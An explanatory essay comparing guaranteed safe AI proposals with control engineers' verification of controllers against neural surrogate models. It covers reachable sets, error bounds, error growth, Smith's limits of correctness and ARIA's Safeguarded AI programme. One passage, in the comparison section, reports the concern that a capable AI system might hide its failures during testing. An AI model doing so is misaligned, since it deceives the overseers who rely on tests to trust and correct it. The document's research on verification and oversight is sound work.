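# What verifying control loops with neural plant models teaches about guaranteed safe AI

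## What would it mean to certify an AI system against a learned world model?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for letting an AI system act only after a separate program, the verifier, has shown that the action is acceptably safe. To do this, the verifier uses a world model, which is a mathematical description, now usually learned from data, of what happens in the world after an action. Control engineers have long worked in a similar way. They prove that an aircraft or a car will stay within safe limits by reasoning about equations that describe the machine, and some now replace those equations with a neural network trained on recordings of the machine. They have therefore already faced, on a small scale, the question that guaranteed safe AI raises on a very large one, which is what a proof about a learned model establishes about the real thing.

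### The three parts, and a car

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) named this family of approaches and defined a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components together. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides an auditable proof certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

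In symbols, for a plan $\pi$, a world model $M$ and a tolerated risk $\varepsilon$, the verifier tries to establish that

$$P_M(\pi \text{ violates the specification}) \le \varepsilon.$$

The small $M$ is easy to overlook. It means that the verifier computes this probability inside the model.

Co-authors Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber discussed a driving example in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, described a large neural network that takes in eight camera views, a position, a map and a destination, and outputs commands to steer, accelerate or brake. Nobody can tell from the network's weights why it brakes when it does. A separate world model uses Newtonian mechanics and an explicit list of the objects around the car and their momentum. The specification limits how sharply the car's own momentum may change, which rules out collisions.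 Before a command takes effect, the verifier computes the world model's predictions for the next few time steps. If they stay within the specification, the car carries out the command. Otherwise, it slows down or pulls over.

Goldhaber liked the example and said the leading self-driving companies probably do versions of this already. He also pointed out that the specification is harder to write than it looks. For example, a car should almost never cross a double yellow line, except when it has to cross to avoid hitting a person in the road.

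The network in this story may well contain some model of traffic, but the definition calls for a world model that is separate from the AI system so that people can inspect it. Ammann described the whole arrangement as a gate. The AI system may act, but each proposed action has to pass the gate first. Older proposals for keeping an AI "in a box" instead limited the channels through which it could affect the world, for instance by allowing it only to answer questions. Many of the authors would add a runtime monitor, which keeps comparing real observations with the world model's predictions after the action has begun, and a more conservative backup system that takes over when the two diverge.

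The definition also sets criteria for the parts, the third of which is that all relevant future effects should be modelled. For the car, "relevant" covers the lorry ahead, the state of the road and probably the driver behind. For an AI system that writes software or advises a ministry, the list has no obvious end, and people who have studied the proposal closely disagree on whether anyone could complete it.

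### Six levels of world model

A world model can be anything from a video predictor to a theory of physics, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much confidence each would justify if somebody managed to build it:

- Level 0: no explicit world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the details of the AI system.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator, which people can query but whose workings they can't read.
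- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that human scientists have written.
- Level 3: probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with the help of machine learning, that human experts in the domain have audited in full.
- Level 4: models that come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
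- Level 5: no particular world model. The guarantee has to hold in every possible world.

Few of the properties people want from a car hold in every possible world, so for most purposes Level 4 is the highest useful level on the scale.

A neural network trained to imitate the world falls at Level 1, one step above having no world model at all. The framework allows it, since a verifier can compute a bound against a black box, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't treat it as good grounds for confidence. Ammann explained in the podcast that if people don't know what a hidden world model contains, they don't know how it will behave in situations unlike its training data. She wants models that experts can check against the best available science. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter who defended the proposal also had doubts about black boxes. The commenter wrote that one could train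 a black box to predict exactly the variables that a definition of harm needs, but might not trust it very much, unless perhaps it came with a guarantee from learning theory (a theorem limiting how wrong a trained model can be on new inputs).

Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 means moving from prediction to causation. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, uses a car to explain why that matters. A predictive model can learn that poor visibility is correlated with more collisions. But someone certifying the car needs to know how worse visibility or a degraded sensor would affect its safety, and a correlation in old data may not answer that. Zou's broader criticism is that current learned world models serve prediction and planning, while the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often stay outside the model. That would put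 most of what people now call world models at Level 1.

### The same idea in control engineering

Control engineers call the machine the *plant*. The *controller* is the program that reads the plant's state and chooses an input, such as a braking force. The input changes the state, the controller reads the new state, and so on round; the two together form the *closed loop*. If $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $u_t$ the input, then

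$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t),$$

where $f$ is the true behaviour of the plant and $\pi$ is the controller. Usually nobody has $f$ exactly. Engineers may then train a neural network $\hat f$ on recorded data and verify the loop with $\hat f$ in the plant's place. A network in that role is a *surrogate*.

What they compute is the *reachable set*: all the states that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. Call the starting set $R_0$. Then

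$$R_{t+1} = \{\hat f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in R_t\},$$

and the loop passes if none of these sets, up to some time limit, contains an unsafe state. This is a stronger check than the one Labenz described. A simulation follows one trajectory at a time, while the reachable set contains every trajectory from every starting state, including those that no tester would have thought to try.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry and its controller brakes as hard as it can. The state is the gap and the speed. A surrogate trained on recordings from dry roads predicts a steady deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. Engineers want to verify the controller for all gaps from 45 to 50 metres and all speeds from 18 to 20 metres per second. A car at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. The worst case is a speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 45 metres, where the car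 stops after 25 metres, 20 metres short of the lorry. In the model, the reachable set therefore never touches the lorry. This calculation covers infinitely many starting states, which no programme of test drives could do.

If the road is wet and worn, and the car's real deceleration is 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop from the same worst-case start but has only 45. Although every line of the proof is still correct, the car hits the lorry at a little over 6 metres per second, or roughly 23 kilometres an hour.

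The parts of the two fields match up like this:

| Control engineering | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|
| Plant | The part of the world that the AI system affects |
| Surrogate | World model |
| Controller | AI system |
| Unsafe states that the loop must avoid | Safety specification |
| Program that computes reachable sets | Verifier |

The match is good enough to learn from, but it is loose in at least three places.

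It is easier to decide what to include in a model of a plant than in a model of the world around a general AI system. The engineer in the toy case chose a gap and a speed as the state. Leaving out road friction was an ordinary mistake, and adding a third variable fixes it. A plant has a short list of candidates for such variables, and people who have built similar machines know most of them. Someone modelling the world around a general AI system has no such list to start from, and much of it would have to describe how people behave.

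The controller also differs from the AI system. In a typical verification problem, the controller is a fixed function, often a small network, and engineers verify it once, for a whole region of states, before switching it on. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open what the AI system is. It may be a large general model that invents a new plan for each problem, so the verifier has to check each plan as the system produces it. In the podcast, Ammann gave two reasons not to rely on tests of such a system, neither of which applies to a brake controller. The system might actively hide its failures during testing, and a powerful enough system will push the world into conditions that nobody has data on.

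If engineers doubt a surrogate, they can usually record more data from the machine in the doubtful region, or drive the verified manoeuvre on a test track with a foam lorry. For many of the plans that people would most like to have certified, such as a change to how a national power grid balances its load, a full rehearsal on the real system would carry the risks that the guarantee was supposed to rule out.

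### Why every such proof is relative to a model

The wet road is an example of a point that Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. His paper, *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), begins with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back, which the designers had not anticipated. People stopped the error from going further, partly because they knew things that the radar system could not represent, such as that Khrushchev was in New York. According to another account, *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, the Canadian air marshal in command needed some 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false.

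Smith asked whether proving the warning program correct would have helped, and answered no. Designers first form a model of the situation, then write both the program and its specification in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that anything obeying the program will satisfy the specification, but it does not check the model against the world. The proof can be flawless even if the model of the sky contains missiles and aircraft but no moon. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call such a result correctness, and proposed calling it relative consistency.

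His second, smaller example shows a different way to fail. A programmer specifies a program that takes a number C and returns A and B such that A × B = C, then writes it and proves that it meets the specification. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. If the programmer forbids 1 as an answer, the next version may return −1 and −14. The model of arithmetic is fine, but the specification doesn't capture what its author wanted. In the vocabulary of guaranteed safe AI, the factoring program is a failure of the safety specification and the moon is a failure of the world model, and a perfect verifier would not have caught either one.

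Simulation doesn't get around this, because a simulator is built from the same sort of model. Smith had in mind the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned American missile shield, whose estimated ten million lines of code nobody would be able to test in a real attack. A learned world model has the same limitation. An engineer who runs a plan in the trained simulator, sees it succeed, and then proves that it succeeds there has checked the plan against the model twice without checking whether the model matches the world.

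Learned models also remove a benefit of verification that Smith acknowledged. He wrote that trying to prove a program correct forces its designers to spell out their model, and that they often find mistakes while doing so. With a Level 1 simulator, nobody spells out the model. If the moon were left out, it would be missing from the training data rather than from the designers' notes, where a reader might notice the gap.

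Proponents of guaranteed safe AI accept that their guarantees are relative to a model. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges this and says that no model represents the world perfectly. Her main answer is that the model can err on the safe side by allowing for everything the real system might do, and more. In the podcast, she also argued that outsiders can attack the assumptions behind a guarantee when its model is explicit, whereas the assumptions behind a black box are just as numerous and much harder to find. This second answer is good for Level 3 but weak for Level 1.

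Smith's argument suggests that runtime monitoring is useful even when one has a proof. The proof covers only the relation between the AI system and the model, while monitoring checks the relation between the model and the world. A sceptic replying to Ammann's post called monitoring an excellent idea but objected that it would be pointless if one really believed one had a guarantee. The sceptic does have a point about the word "guaranteed", which makes it easy to forget that the model may not match the world.

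Smith claimed that nobody has a guarantee that a model is right, and that in 1985 there was no theory of how models relate to the world. But he thought modelling had its best chance where the relevant objects and relationships are regular and settled in advance, as with warehouse inventories or the flight paths of landing aircraft, and a much poorer one where human intentions are involved. A brake on a test track is about as regular as physical systems get. Since 1985, control engineers have tried to supply part of the missing theory for individual machines by measuring or proving a limit on how far the surrogate can differ from the plant.

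Regulators and lawyers have started to ask for something similar. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a brief for policymakers, urges them to ask whether a learned environment matches reality closely enough to train or test a system or guide a real decision. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) goes further and puts validation first, because an error in the learned environment spreads to every certification that relies on it. It calls for real-world validation before anyone deploys a system trained in simulation, which in the toy case would have meant a drive in the rain. It also calls for safe behaviour in conditions that the learned environment left out or got wrong.

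### Where the main funded effort stands

The largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, designed and directed it. Under his original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". The programme had three technical areas: scaffolding (the languages and tools for models and proofs), machine learning, and applications.

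ARIA ended the machine-learning track in November 2025, while it was still choosing whom to fund for its second phase. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. Each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the track was meant to develop would soon arrive by default, so a dedicated team would add much less than it had seemed. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the track immediately, and they did.

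Ammann, who has since become programme director, published a new thesis in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the change of course. AI had progressed faster than expected, which led ARIA to move the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tooling. Timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Neither reason involves a failed attempt to build a world model, and ARIA said in 2025 that its conviction in the vision was unchanged. The pivot is therefore not evidence against world models, but the programme is not evidence for them either, because the demanding test, a guarantee for an AI system acting in a messy physical or social setting, is now further away.

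The first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's main idea in the interview was a formally verified firewall for links between pieces of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control, that once ran over dedicated wires and now run over the internet. This has a precedent in HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA says it is starting with cybersecurity because the problem is urgent, as AI is making attackers more capable, and because information technology gives faster feedback. Software has another advantage, which fits Smith's argument, in that a program and its formal description are nearly the same. Most of the remaining gap between model and world lies in the hardware and in what attackers do outside the digital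 channels.

Work on physical systems is still planned for later. Ammann describes a closed loop of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate covering their combined behaviour, and names energy, transport and medical devices among the possible domains. Some funding for applications was still unallocated in May 2026, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

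## How does a proof about a neural model of a machine become a claim about the machine?

The proof about the braking car failed on the wet road because the surrogate put the deceleration at 8 metres per second squared when it was 4, and the calculation didn't allow for an error that large. If the engineers had known that the surrogate could be off by 4 in either direction, they could have computed the reachable set for every deceleration from 4 to 12, found the lorry inside it, and rejected the controller. Control engineers carry proofs over from models to machines in roughly this way. They bound the model's error, assume the worst error within that bound at every step, and check whether the loop is still safe.

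### Pushing a set of states around the loop

The underlying calculation is easiest to follow on a toy problem. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, used the "mountain car", an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb the right-hand one. Its state is a position $p$ and a velocity $v$. A small neural network reads both and picks an action $u$, which is to push left (−1), coast (0) or push right (1). One time step changes the state as follows:

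$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.0015\,u_t - 0.0025\cos(3p_t).$$

The procedure then runs like this:

1. Choose the starting states and divide them into small rectangular cells. Julian and Kochenderfer let the car start anywhere and ended up with 341,523 cells.
2. For each cell, use a network verification tool to find every action that the controller could pick somewhere in that cell. Nearly all cells have only one. Where a cell straddles the boundary between two actions, the calculation has to follow both.
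3. Push the cell through the plant model by working out the extreme values. Take the cell with positions from −0.50 to −0.49 and velocities from 0.010 to 0.012, and suppose the controller pushes right. The next position lies between −0.490 and −0.478, and the next velocity between about 0.0112 and 0.0133.
4. Mark every cell that this new region touches. All the marked cells together form the next reachable set. Go back to step 2 with those cells.
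5. After each round, check whether the set overlaps with the unsafe states.

The mountain car has no unsafe states, so Julian and Kochenderfer checked whether the car always reaches the top. The reachable set shrank until only the goal was left, which proved that the car always gets there.

Steps 2 to 4 round outwards, so the computed set contains every state that the model can reach, plus some that it can't. If the set contains no unsafe states, the loop is safe in the model. If it does contain some, the model may be able to reach them or the rounding may have added them, and engineers can only find out which by using smaller cells or a cleverer method. Smaller cells take a lot of computation, because the number of cells multiplies with every variable in the state.

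A quick sample can't replace step 2, because it could miss an action that leads somewhere bad. Julian and Kochenderfer ran the controller at 100 random points in each cell and found all but one of the 344,127 combinations of a cell and a possible action. That is a very good result for a test, but a proof has to cover every combination.

With a surrogate, only step 3 changes. The plant model is now a network too, so the tools that bound the controller's outputs can also bound the plant model's.

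### Why engineers put a network in the plant's place

The simplest reason to use a neural model of a machine is that nobody has the machine's equations, only recordings. Another is that a simulator may be too slow, or its equations too awkward, for a reachability tool to handle.

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, tried this on adaptive cruise control, where a car has to keep a safe distance from the one in front. Their surrogates were neural ODEs, in which a network outputs the state's rate of change and a solver adds up the changes over time. They trained a linear and a nonlinear surrogate on simulation data, then verified the same controller with each surrogate and with the original equations. All three loops were safe. Verification took 14.9 seconds with the original equations, 0.86 seconds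 with the linear surrogate and 998.7 seconds with the nonlinear one, so using a surrogate can make verification much faster or much slower.

The comparison did not allow for the difference between the learned plants and the original. Readers can trust the result for the original plant because Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified that plant too. An engineer with a real car and no equations for it would have had only the proofs about the learned plants.

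Cameras give the strongest reason to use a neural plant model, because no equation gives the picture that a camera will take from a given spot. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway using pictures from a camera on its wing. Two short equations describe the aircraft's motion. For the pictures, the paper uses a solution from Katz and colleagues, who had trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, to draw the picture from the aircraft's position and heading. Two further inputs stand for everything else that varies between pictures. Joining the generator to the controller's own network forms a single network that takes in a position and heading rather than an image, and reachability tools can work with that. The images had to be heavily simplified,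 from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey. In the proof, the camera counts as part of the plant, since it is part of what happens between one steering command and the next.

The two further inputs are a weak point because a verifier can let each of them vary from −0.8 to 0.8, but nobody can say which weather or light that range covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore trained an image generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting, so that a range of inputs means a range of conditions. They also built a stronger verification procedure. On an emergency-braking benchmark with an existing GAN, it classified the whole state space as safe or unsafe, while the best earlier verifier had left 38% undecided. On the colour version of the benchmark, which nobody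 had verified before, it classified over 80% with their own generator.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the GAN's extra inputs, so that each state gives exactly one picture. Its bounds on how safely the loop behaves are 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Some of this is real progress, because a GAN's wide input range produces pictures that no camera would take. But a generator with one picture per state also leaves out real variation, such as fog or a low sun, and that narrows the bounds too.

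Geng and colleagues trained their generator to keep the difference between the controller's actions on generated and real pictures small on average over evenly sampled states. This is the right quantity to minimize because the rest of the loop responds only to the controller's action, so most of the pixels don't matter. But a small average difference is not enough to carry a proof over to the real aircraft or car. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful.

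### Adding the model's error to every step

Stating that extent exactly takes a little notation. As before, $f$ is the real plant, $\hat f$ the surrogate and $\pi$ the controller. Let $D$ be a region of states and actions in which the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\|f(x,u) - \hat f(x,u)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } (x,u) \text{ in } D.$$

This is a uniform error bound. (The letter $\varepsilon$ is now a distance in the state space, not the tolerated risk that it stood for earlier.) Take the starting set $S_0$, and at each step add every possible disturbance $d$ of size up to $\varepsilon$:

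$$S_{t+1} = \{\hat f(x,\pi(x)) + d \;:\; x \in S_t,\ \|d\| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The real system is safe for $T$ steps if it starts in $S_0$, the enlarged sets (together with the actions the controller takes in them) stay inside $D$, and none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

The real state is in $S_t$ at every step $t$ up to $T$, which can be proved by induction. The real state starts in $S_0$. If it is in $S_t$ at step $t$, the real next state differs from the surrogate's prediction by at most $\varepsilon$, because $S_t$ lies inside $D$. The calculation already allows for a disturbance of that size, so the real next state is in $S_{t+1}$. The surrogate with its disturbance is a *sound overapproximation* of the plant, meaning that its possible behaviours include everything the plant can do, and perhaps more.

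Julian and Kochenderfer did this for the mountain car by adding a disturbance of up to $w$ to the push. With $w = 0.25$, the velocity range in the worked step widens from 0.0112–0.0133 to 0.0109–0.0137. They proved that the car reaches the top for disturbances up to 0.25. In simulations where the disturbance always worked against the car, it reached the top for any disturbance below 0.5. Rounding outwards therefore lost about half of the true margin, which is acceptable in exchange for a guarantee if the machine has margin to spare.

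The bound has to hold everywhere in $D$ because a trajectory can go wrong if it passes through even one place where the model is inaccurate. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) tested a network that predicts the next 50 states of a two-variable system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, well below the tolerance of 0.1 they wanted to verify. Their verifier confirmed the tolerance on 99.03% of the region but also found two starting points, both near a corner, where the prediction was off by more than 0.1. They think the training data probably had too few points near the corners. An average error would not reveal these failures, and a controller that drives the system into corners would encounter them constantly.

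The condition about staying inside $D$ is easier to overlook. Suppose a car corrects its drift from the middle of its lane, and a surrogate predicts that each correction leaves 90% of the drift. Engineers have established that this prediction is accurate to within 0.2 metres for drifts of up to 1 metre. Beyond 1 metre the car is on gravel, where the drift doubles at every step, and at 3 metres there is a ditch. The car starts with a drift of up to 0.95 metres.

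The surrogate alone predicts 0.86 metres, then 0.77, and so on towards zero, so it never gets near the gravel. But the enlarged set reaches 0.855 + 0.2 = 1.055 metres after one step, which is outside $D$. A verifier that kept using the same $\varepsilon$ there would compute sets that grow towards 2 metres without reaching the ditch, and it would report that the car is safe. A real car with the full 0.2 metres of error goes from 0.95 to 1.055, then to 2.11 on the gravel, then to 4.22. If the engineers can reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.05, the enlarged set shrinks from the first step and stays on the asphalt, and the proof holds.

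ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues ran into this problem with the taxiing aircraft. They approximated the controller by a linear formula in each cell, and each formula had to hold wherever the aircraft might go during one time step. But they needed the formula to work out where the aircraft might go. They therefore guessed a region from simulated runs, added a margin, computed the reachable set and checked that it stayed inside the region. If it didn't, they enlarged the region and tried again. This procedure deals with $D$, but the error bound inside $D$ was harder to establish. They estimated a bound for each cell and then tried to prove it. For about 80% of the cells, leading verification tools could neither confirm nor refute the bound, and in a few of the others the true error was about 5% larger than the bound. They widened all the bounds by 10% and repeated the analysis. The area that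 passed hardly changed, but much of the support for it is still numerical evidence rather than proof.

A verifier can check that the sets stay inside $D$ only for quantities that the model contains. In the wet-road case, the surrogate's error bound held on dry roads. The car left $D$ as soon as the rain started, but no calculation with gaps and speeds could have shown this, because road friction wasn't part of the state. For quantities the model leaves out, "inside $D$" is an assumption that somebody has to check by other means.

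People can also be part of the plant. Julian and Kochenderfer's second example is a network that tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. They modelled the pilot as a range of possible accelerations. For four of the nine advisories, the pilot could choose anything between a quarter and a third of gravity in the advised direction, and for the other five they also assumed no more than a third. Within these limits, they showed that the aircraft are never within 100 feet vertically when they lose horizontal separation. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating people in general this way, with a world model that lists a set of possible behaviours and a verifier that has to accept all of them. The set is hard to choose. The guarantee failed when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed accelerations of up to half of gravity. It also failed when they let the pilot react up to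 three seconds late, until they added a rule against reversing the advice more than once. Failed proofs like this one are useful because they can expose real flaws, in this case in how the system handles slow pilots. But a pilot following one instruction is about as predictable as people get, and the guarantee still depended on whether the assumed limit was a third or half of gravity.

### How errors grow over a long run

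An error made at step 3 is still there at step 4, and the loop may have stretched it in the meantime. Let $L$ be a number such that one step of the surrogate's closed loop multiplies the distance between any two states in $D$ by at most $L$. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the real state and the surrogate's prediction after $t$ steps from the same start. The next gap has two parts: the new model error, which is at most $\varepsilon$, and the old gap, stretched by at most $L$. So

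$$e_{t+1} \le \varepsilon + L\,e_t.$$

Since $e_0 = 0$, the first gap is at most $\varepsilon$, the second at most $\varepsilon(1 + L)$, the third at most $\varepsilon(1 + L + L^2)$, and after $T$ steps

$$e_T \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \ne 1).$$

For $L = 1$ the sum is simply $\varepsilon T$. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound works out as follows:

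| Stretching per step, $L$ | Bound after 50 steps | Bound after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.6 | about 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Making the surrogate more accurate helps little in the first row. Reducing 11.6 to 0.1 would require a surrogate more than a hundred times as accurate, and the bound after 500 steps would still be far too large to be useful. In the last row, the error never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, however long the loop runs.

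Feedback is usually what moves a system from the first row to the last. Suppose a plant follows $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$. If a planner chooses all the inputs in advance, a gap between model and reality grows by 10% at every step. If a controller measures $x$ at every step and applies $u = -0.2x$, the loop becomes $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t$ and gaps shrink by 10% at every step. The plant is the same and the model is no more accurate, but only the system with feedback can have a guarantee that holds for as long as it runs.

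The same thing happens with the taxiing aircraft, which is closer to a real machine. Its controller steers it back towards the centre line. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues computed the reachable set from all starting points within 10 metres of the line and 10 degrees of the right heading, with the steering updated once a second. The set shrank for 20 seconds and then settled in a small area around the centre line. If every state in a set leads only to states in the same set, the proof holds with no time limit.

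Their results also show that verification can fail even for a stable loop if the analysis adds its own error at every step. With one steering update a second, they could prove for 90% of the state space that the aircraft stays on the runway. With ten updates a second the figure fell to 76%, and with a hundred it fell to zero. It fell because the verifier was rounding outwards up to a hundred times as often. The aircraft itself hadn't become more dangerous, since faster updates normally improve control. Treating the steering as continuous raised the figure to 84%.

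A use of AI can have something like an $L$ below 1 only if the system measures the relevant state often, has actions that undo a deviation, and applies them faster than the deviation grows. Adjusting the cooling of a data centre probably qualifies, since rooms warm up slowly and more cooling brings the temperature back down. Releasing software qualifies in part, because engineers can roll back a bad version but can't make leaked passwords secret again. Negotiating a contract, publishing medical advice and trading shares mostly don't qualify. One extra email can lead to a different reply and a different meeting, and nothing makes the two histories converge again. For uses like these, a model that predicts one step ahead very accurately may support only short-term guarantees, or long-term ones about very coarse outcomes.

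Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too chaotic to model well enough. They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. That is right, but with $L = 1.1$ the uncertainty after 50 steps is more than a thousand times the one-step error. The likely result is a *vacuous guarantee*, one that is true but too weak to rule out harm or to permit any useful action. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

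This second reply proves less than it seems to. A pilot reaches the right airport without being able to predict the gusts, because she keeps correcting her course. A capable AI system might likewise reach its goals, with an $L$ below 1 for the things it steers. That wouldn't mean anyone could predict the things it doesn't steer, and a safety specification may well be about those.

### When the model is only probably right

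Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for many steps, in a footnote that they call a very simple example. Suppose there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step over $n$ steps, and that a verifier has proved a policy safe relative to the model. Then the policy should be safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

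Here $\varepsilon$ is a probability rather than a distance. If a model is right 999 times out of 1,000, the formula gives a guarantee of only $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$ over 1,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in under two minutes. To get a 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps, the chance of an error has to be about one in 100,000 per step.

The formula multiplies the chance that the model is right at the first step by the chance that it is right at the second, given that it was right at the first, and so on. So $\varepsilon$ has to limit the chance of an error at each step given that there hasn't been one yet. If we know only that each step taken by itself has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of error, we can conclude only that the system is safe with probability at least $1 - n\varepsilon$. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is zero when $\varepsilon =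 0.001$ but 99% when $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, so the distinction matters little for models good enough to be useful.

The 37% is a lower bound, and the true figure may be much higher, because a wrong prediction doesn't always cause harm and errors tend to cluster. For example, if the road is wet on one journey in 1,000 and the surrogate is wrong throughout that journey, the other 999 go as predicted no matter how many steps each one has. But to certify a higher figure, somebody has to show that errors cluster in this way.

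Predictions of quantities such as speed or temperature are always slightly off, so "wrong" is best read as missing by more than a stated tolerance, with the verifier having already enlarged its sets by that tolerance. The formula then builds on the transfer result by covering the case where the model's error sometimes exceeds the tolerance.

The assumption about actions is the most demanding. The bound has to hold for the actions the verified policy takes, in the states those actions lead to. Suppose a surrogate for a car is right at 999 out of 1,000 recorded moments, and the exceptions are all emergency stops. An error rate of 0.001 may be too pessimistic for a policy that drives gently, but for a policy built to make emergency stops, the chance of an error at each step could be close to 1. An error rate from past data applies to the mix of actions in that data, and choosing a plan because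 the model rates it as safe can shift the mix toward actions that the model predicts less accurately.

### Networks with a certified error bound

All of this takes $\varepsilon$ as given. For some networks, researchers can now prove it.

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, start with a system whose equations they know but which is hard to verify with existing tools. They train a small network to imitate the equations at a set of sample points. They then use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for any point in the region where the network and the equations differ by more than a chosen limit. If the solver finds one, they add it and other nearby points to the training data and train again. If the solver proves there is none, the difference stays within the limit at every point in the region, including those not sampled.

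Their networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the state space into flat-sided pieces and behaves like a simple linear system in each. They can therefore add the network's error as a disturbance and pass the result to SpaceEx, an established tool for verifying systems made of linear pieces.

The systems are tiny, with one to three variables, and the networks have 10 to 28 hidden units. The certified errors are modest. On a two-variable model of a jet engine, whose rates of change reach about 4, the average bound over repeated runs was between 0.058 and 0.11, depending on the size of the network. Verifying this model took 215 seconds, including 194 in the solver. Flow\*, a mature tool that works directly on the equations, needed 1.3 seconds. The method was more useful on four other systems. Flow\* produced no result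 for three of them, which contain square or cube roots, and its error estimates grew very large on the fourth.

The continuous-time transfer theorem behind this has the same limitation. Abate and colleagues define a trajectory as a path that stays inside the region where the bound holds. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a run that leaves the region, and anyone who relies on the guarantee has to show separately that no run leaves.

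The slow part is the solver, and Mathiesen and colleagues found a way to do without it. They divide the region into boxes. In each box they replace the true equations by a straight-line approximation, with a proven limit on how far the equations can bend away from it. Comparing a network with a straight line is a job for ordinary network verification tools. If a box is too large for the approximation to be useful, they split it and try again, but only along the variables that cause the trouble. These are some of the bounds that they certified for networks with three layers of 64 units:

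| System | Variables | Range of each variable | Certified error | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.1 to 10 | 0.007 | 0.56 |
| Jet engine | 2 | −1 to 1 | 0.012 | 19 |
| Steam governor | 3 | −1 to 1 | 0.06 | 69 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | −3 to 3 | 0.25 | 49 |

These errors are in the rate of change. If nothing amplified it, an error of 0.012 in the jet-engine model would add up to 0.018 over the 1.5 time units that Abate and colleagues used for that system. This total is less than the width of their starting set.

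The new method took 95 seconds on the largest system, a spacecraft with seven variables. The solver that Abate and colleagues had used ran out of time after an hour on that system and on seven of the other nine systems with networks of this size. Unlike that solver, the new method also reports which parts of the region passed when others fail. For the network with the bad corner, an engineer could remove the corner from $D$ and keep the rest, provided that the reachable sets then stay away from the corner.

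Handling seven variables in a minute and a half is real progress, but neither method has certified anything about a physical machine. In both papers, the $f$ in the error bound is a formula. The solver can only use $f$ in symbolic form, and the straight-line approximations require limits on how sharply it can bend. The proof shows that the network is close to the equations for a jet engine, but leaves open whether those equations are close to a real engine.

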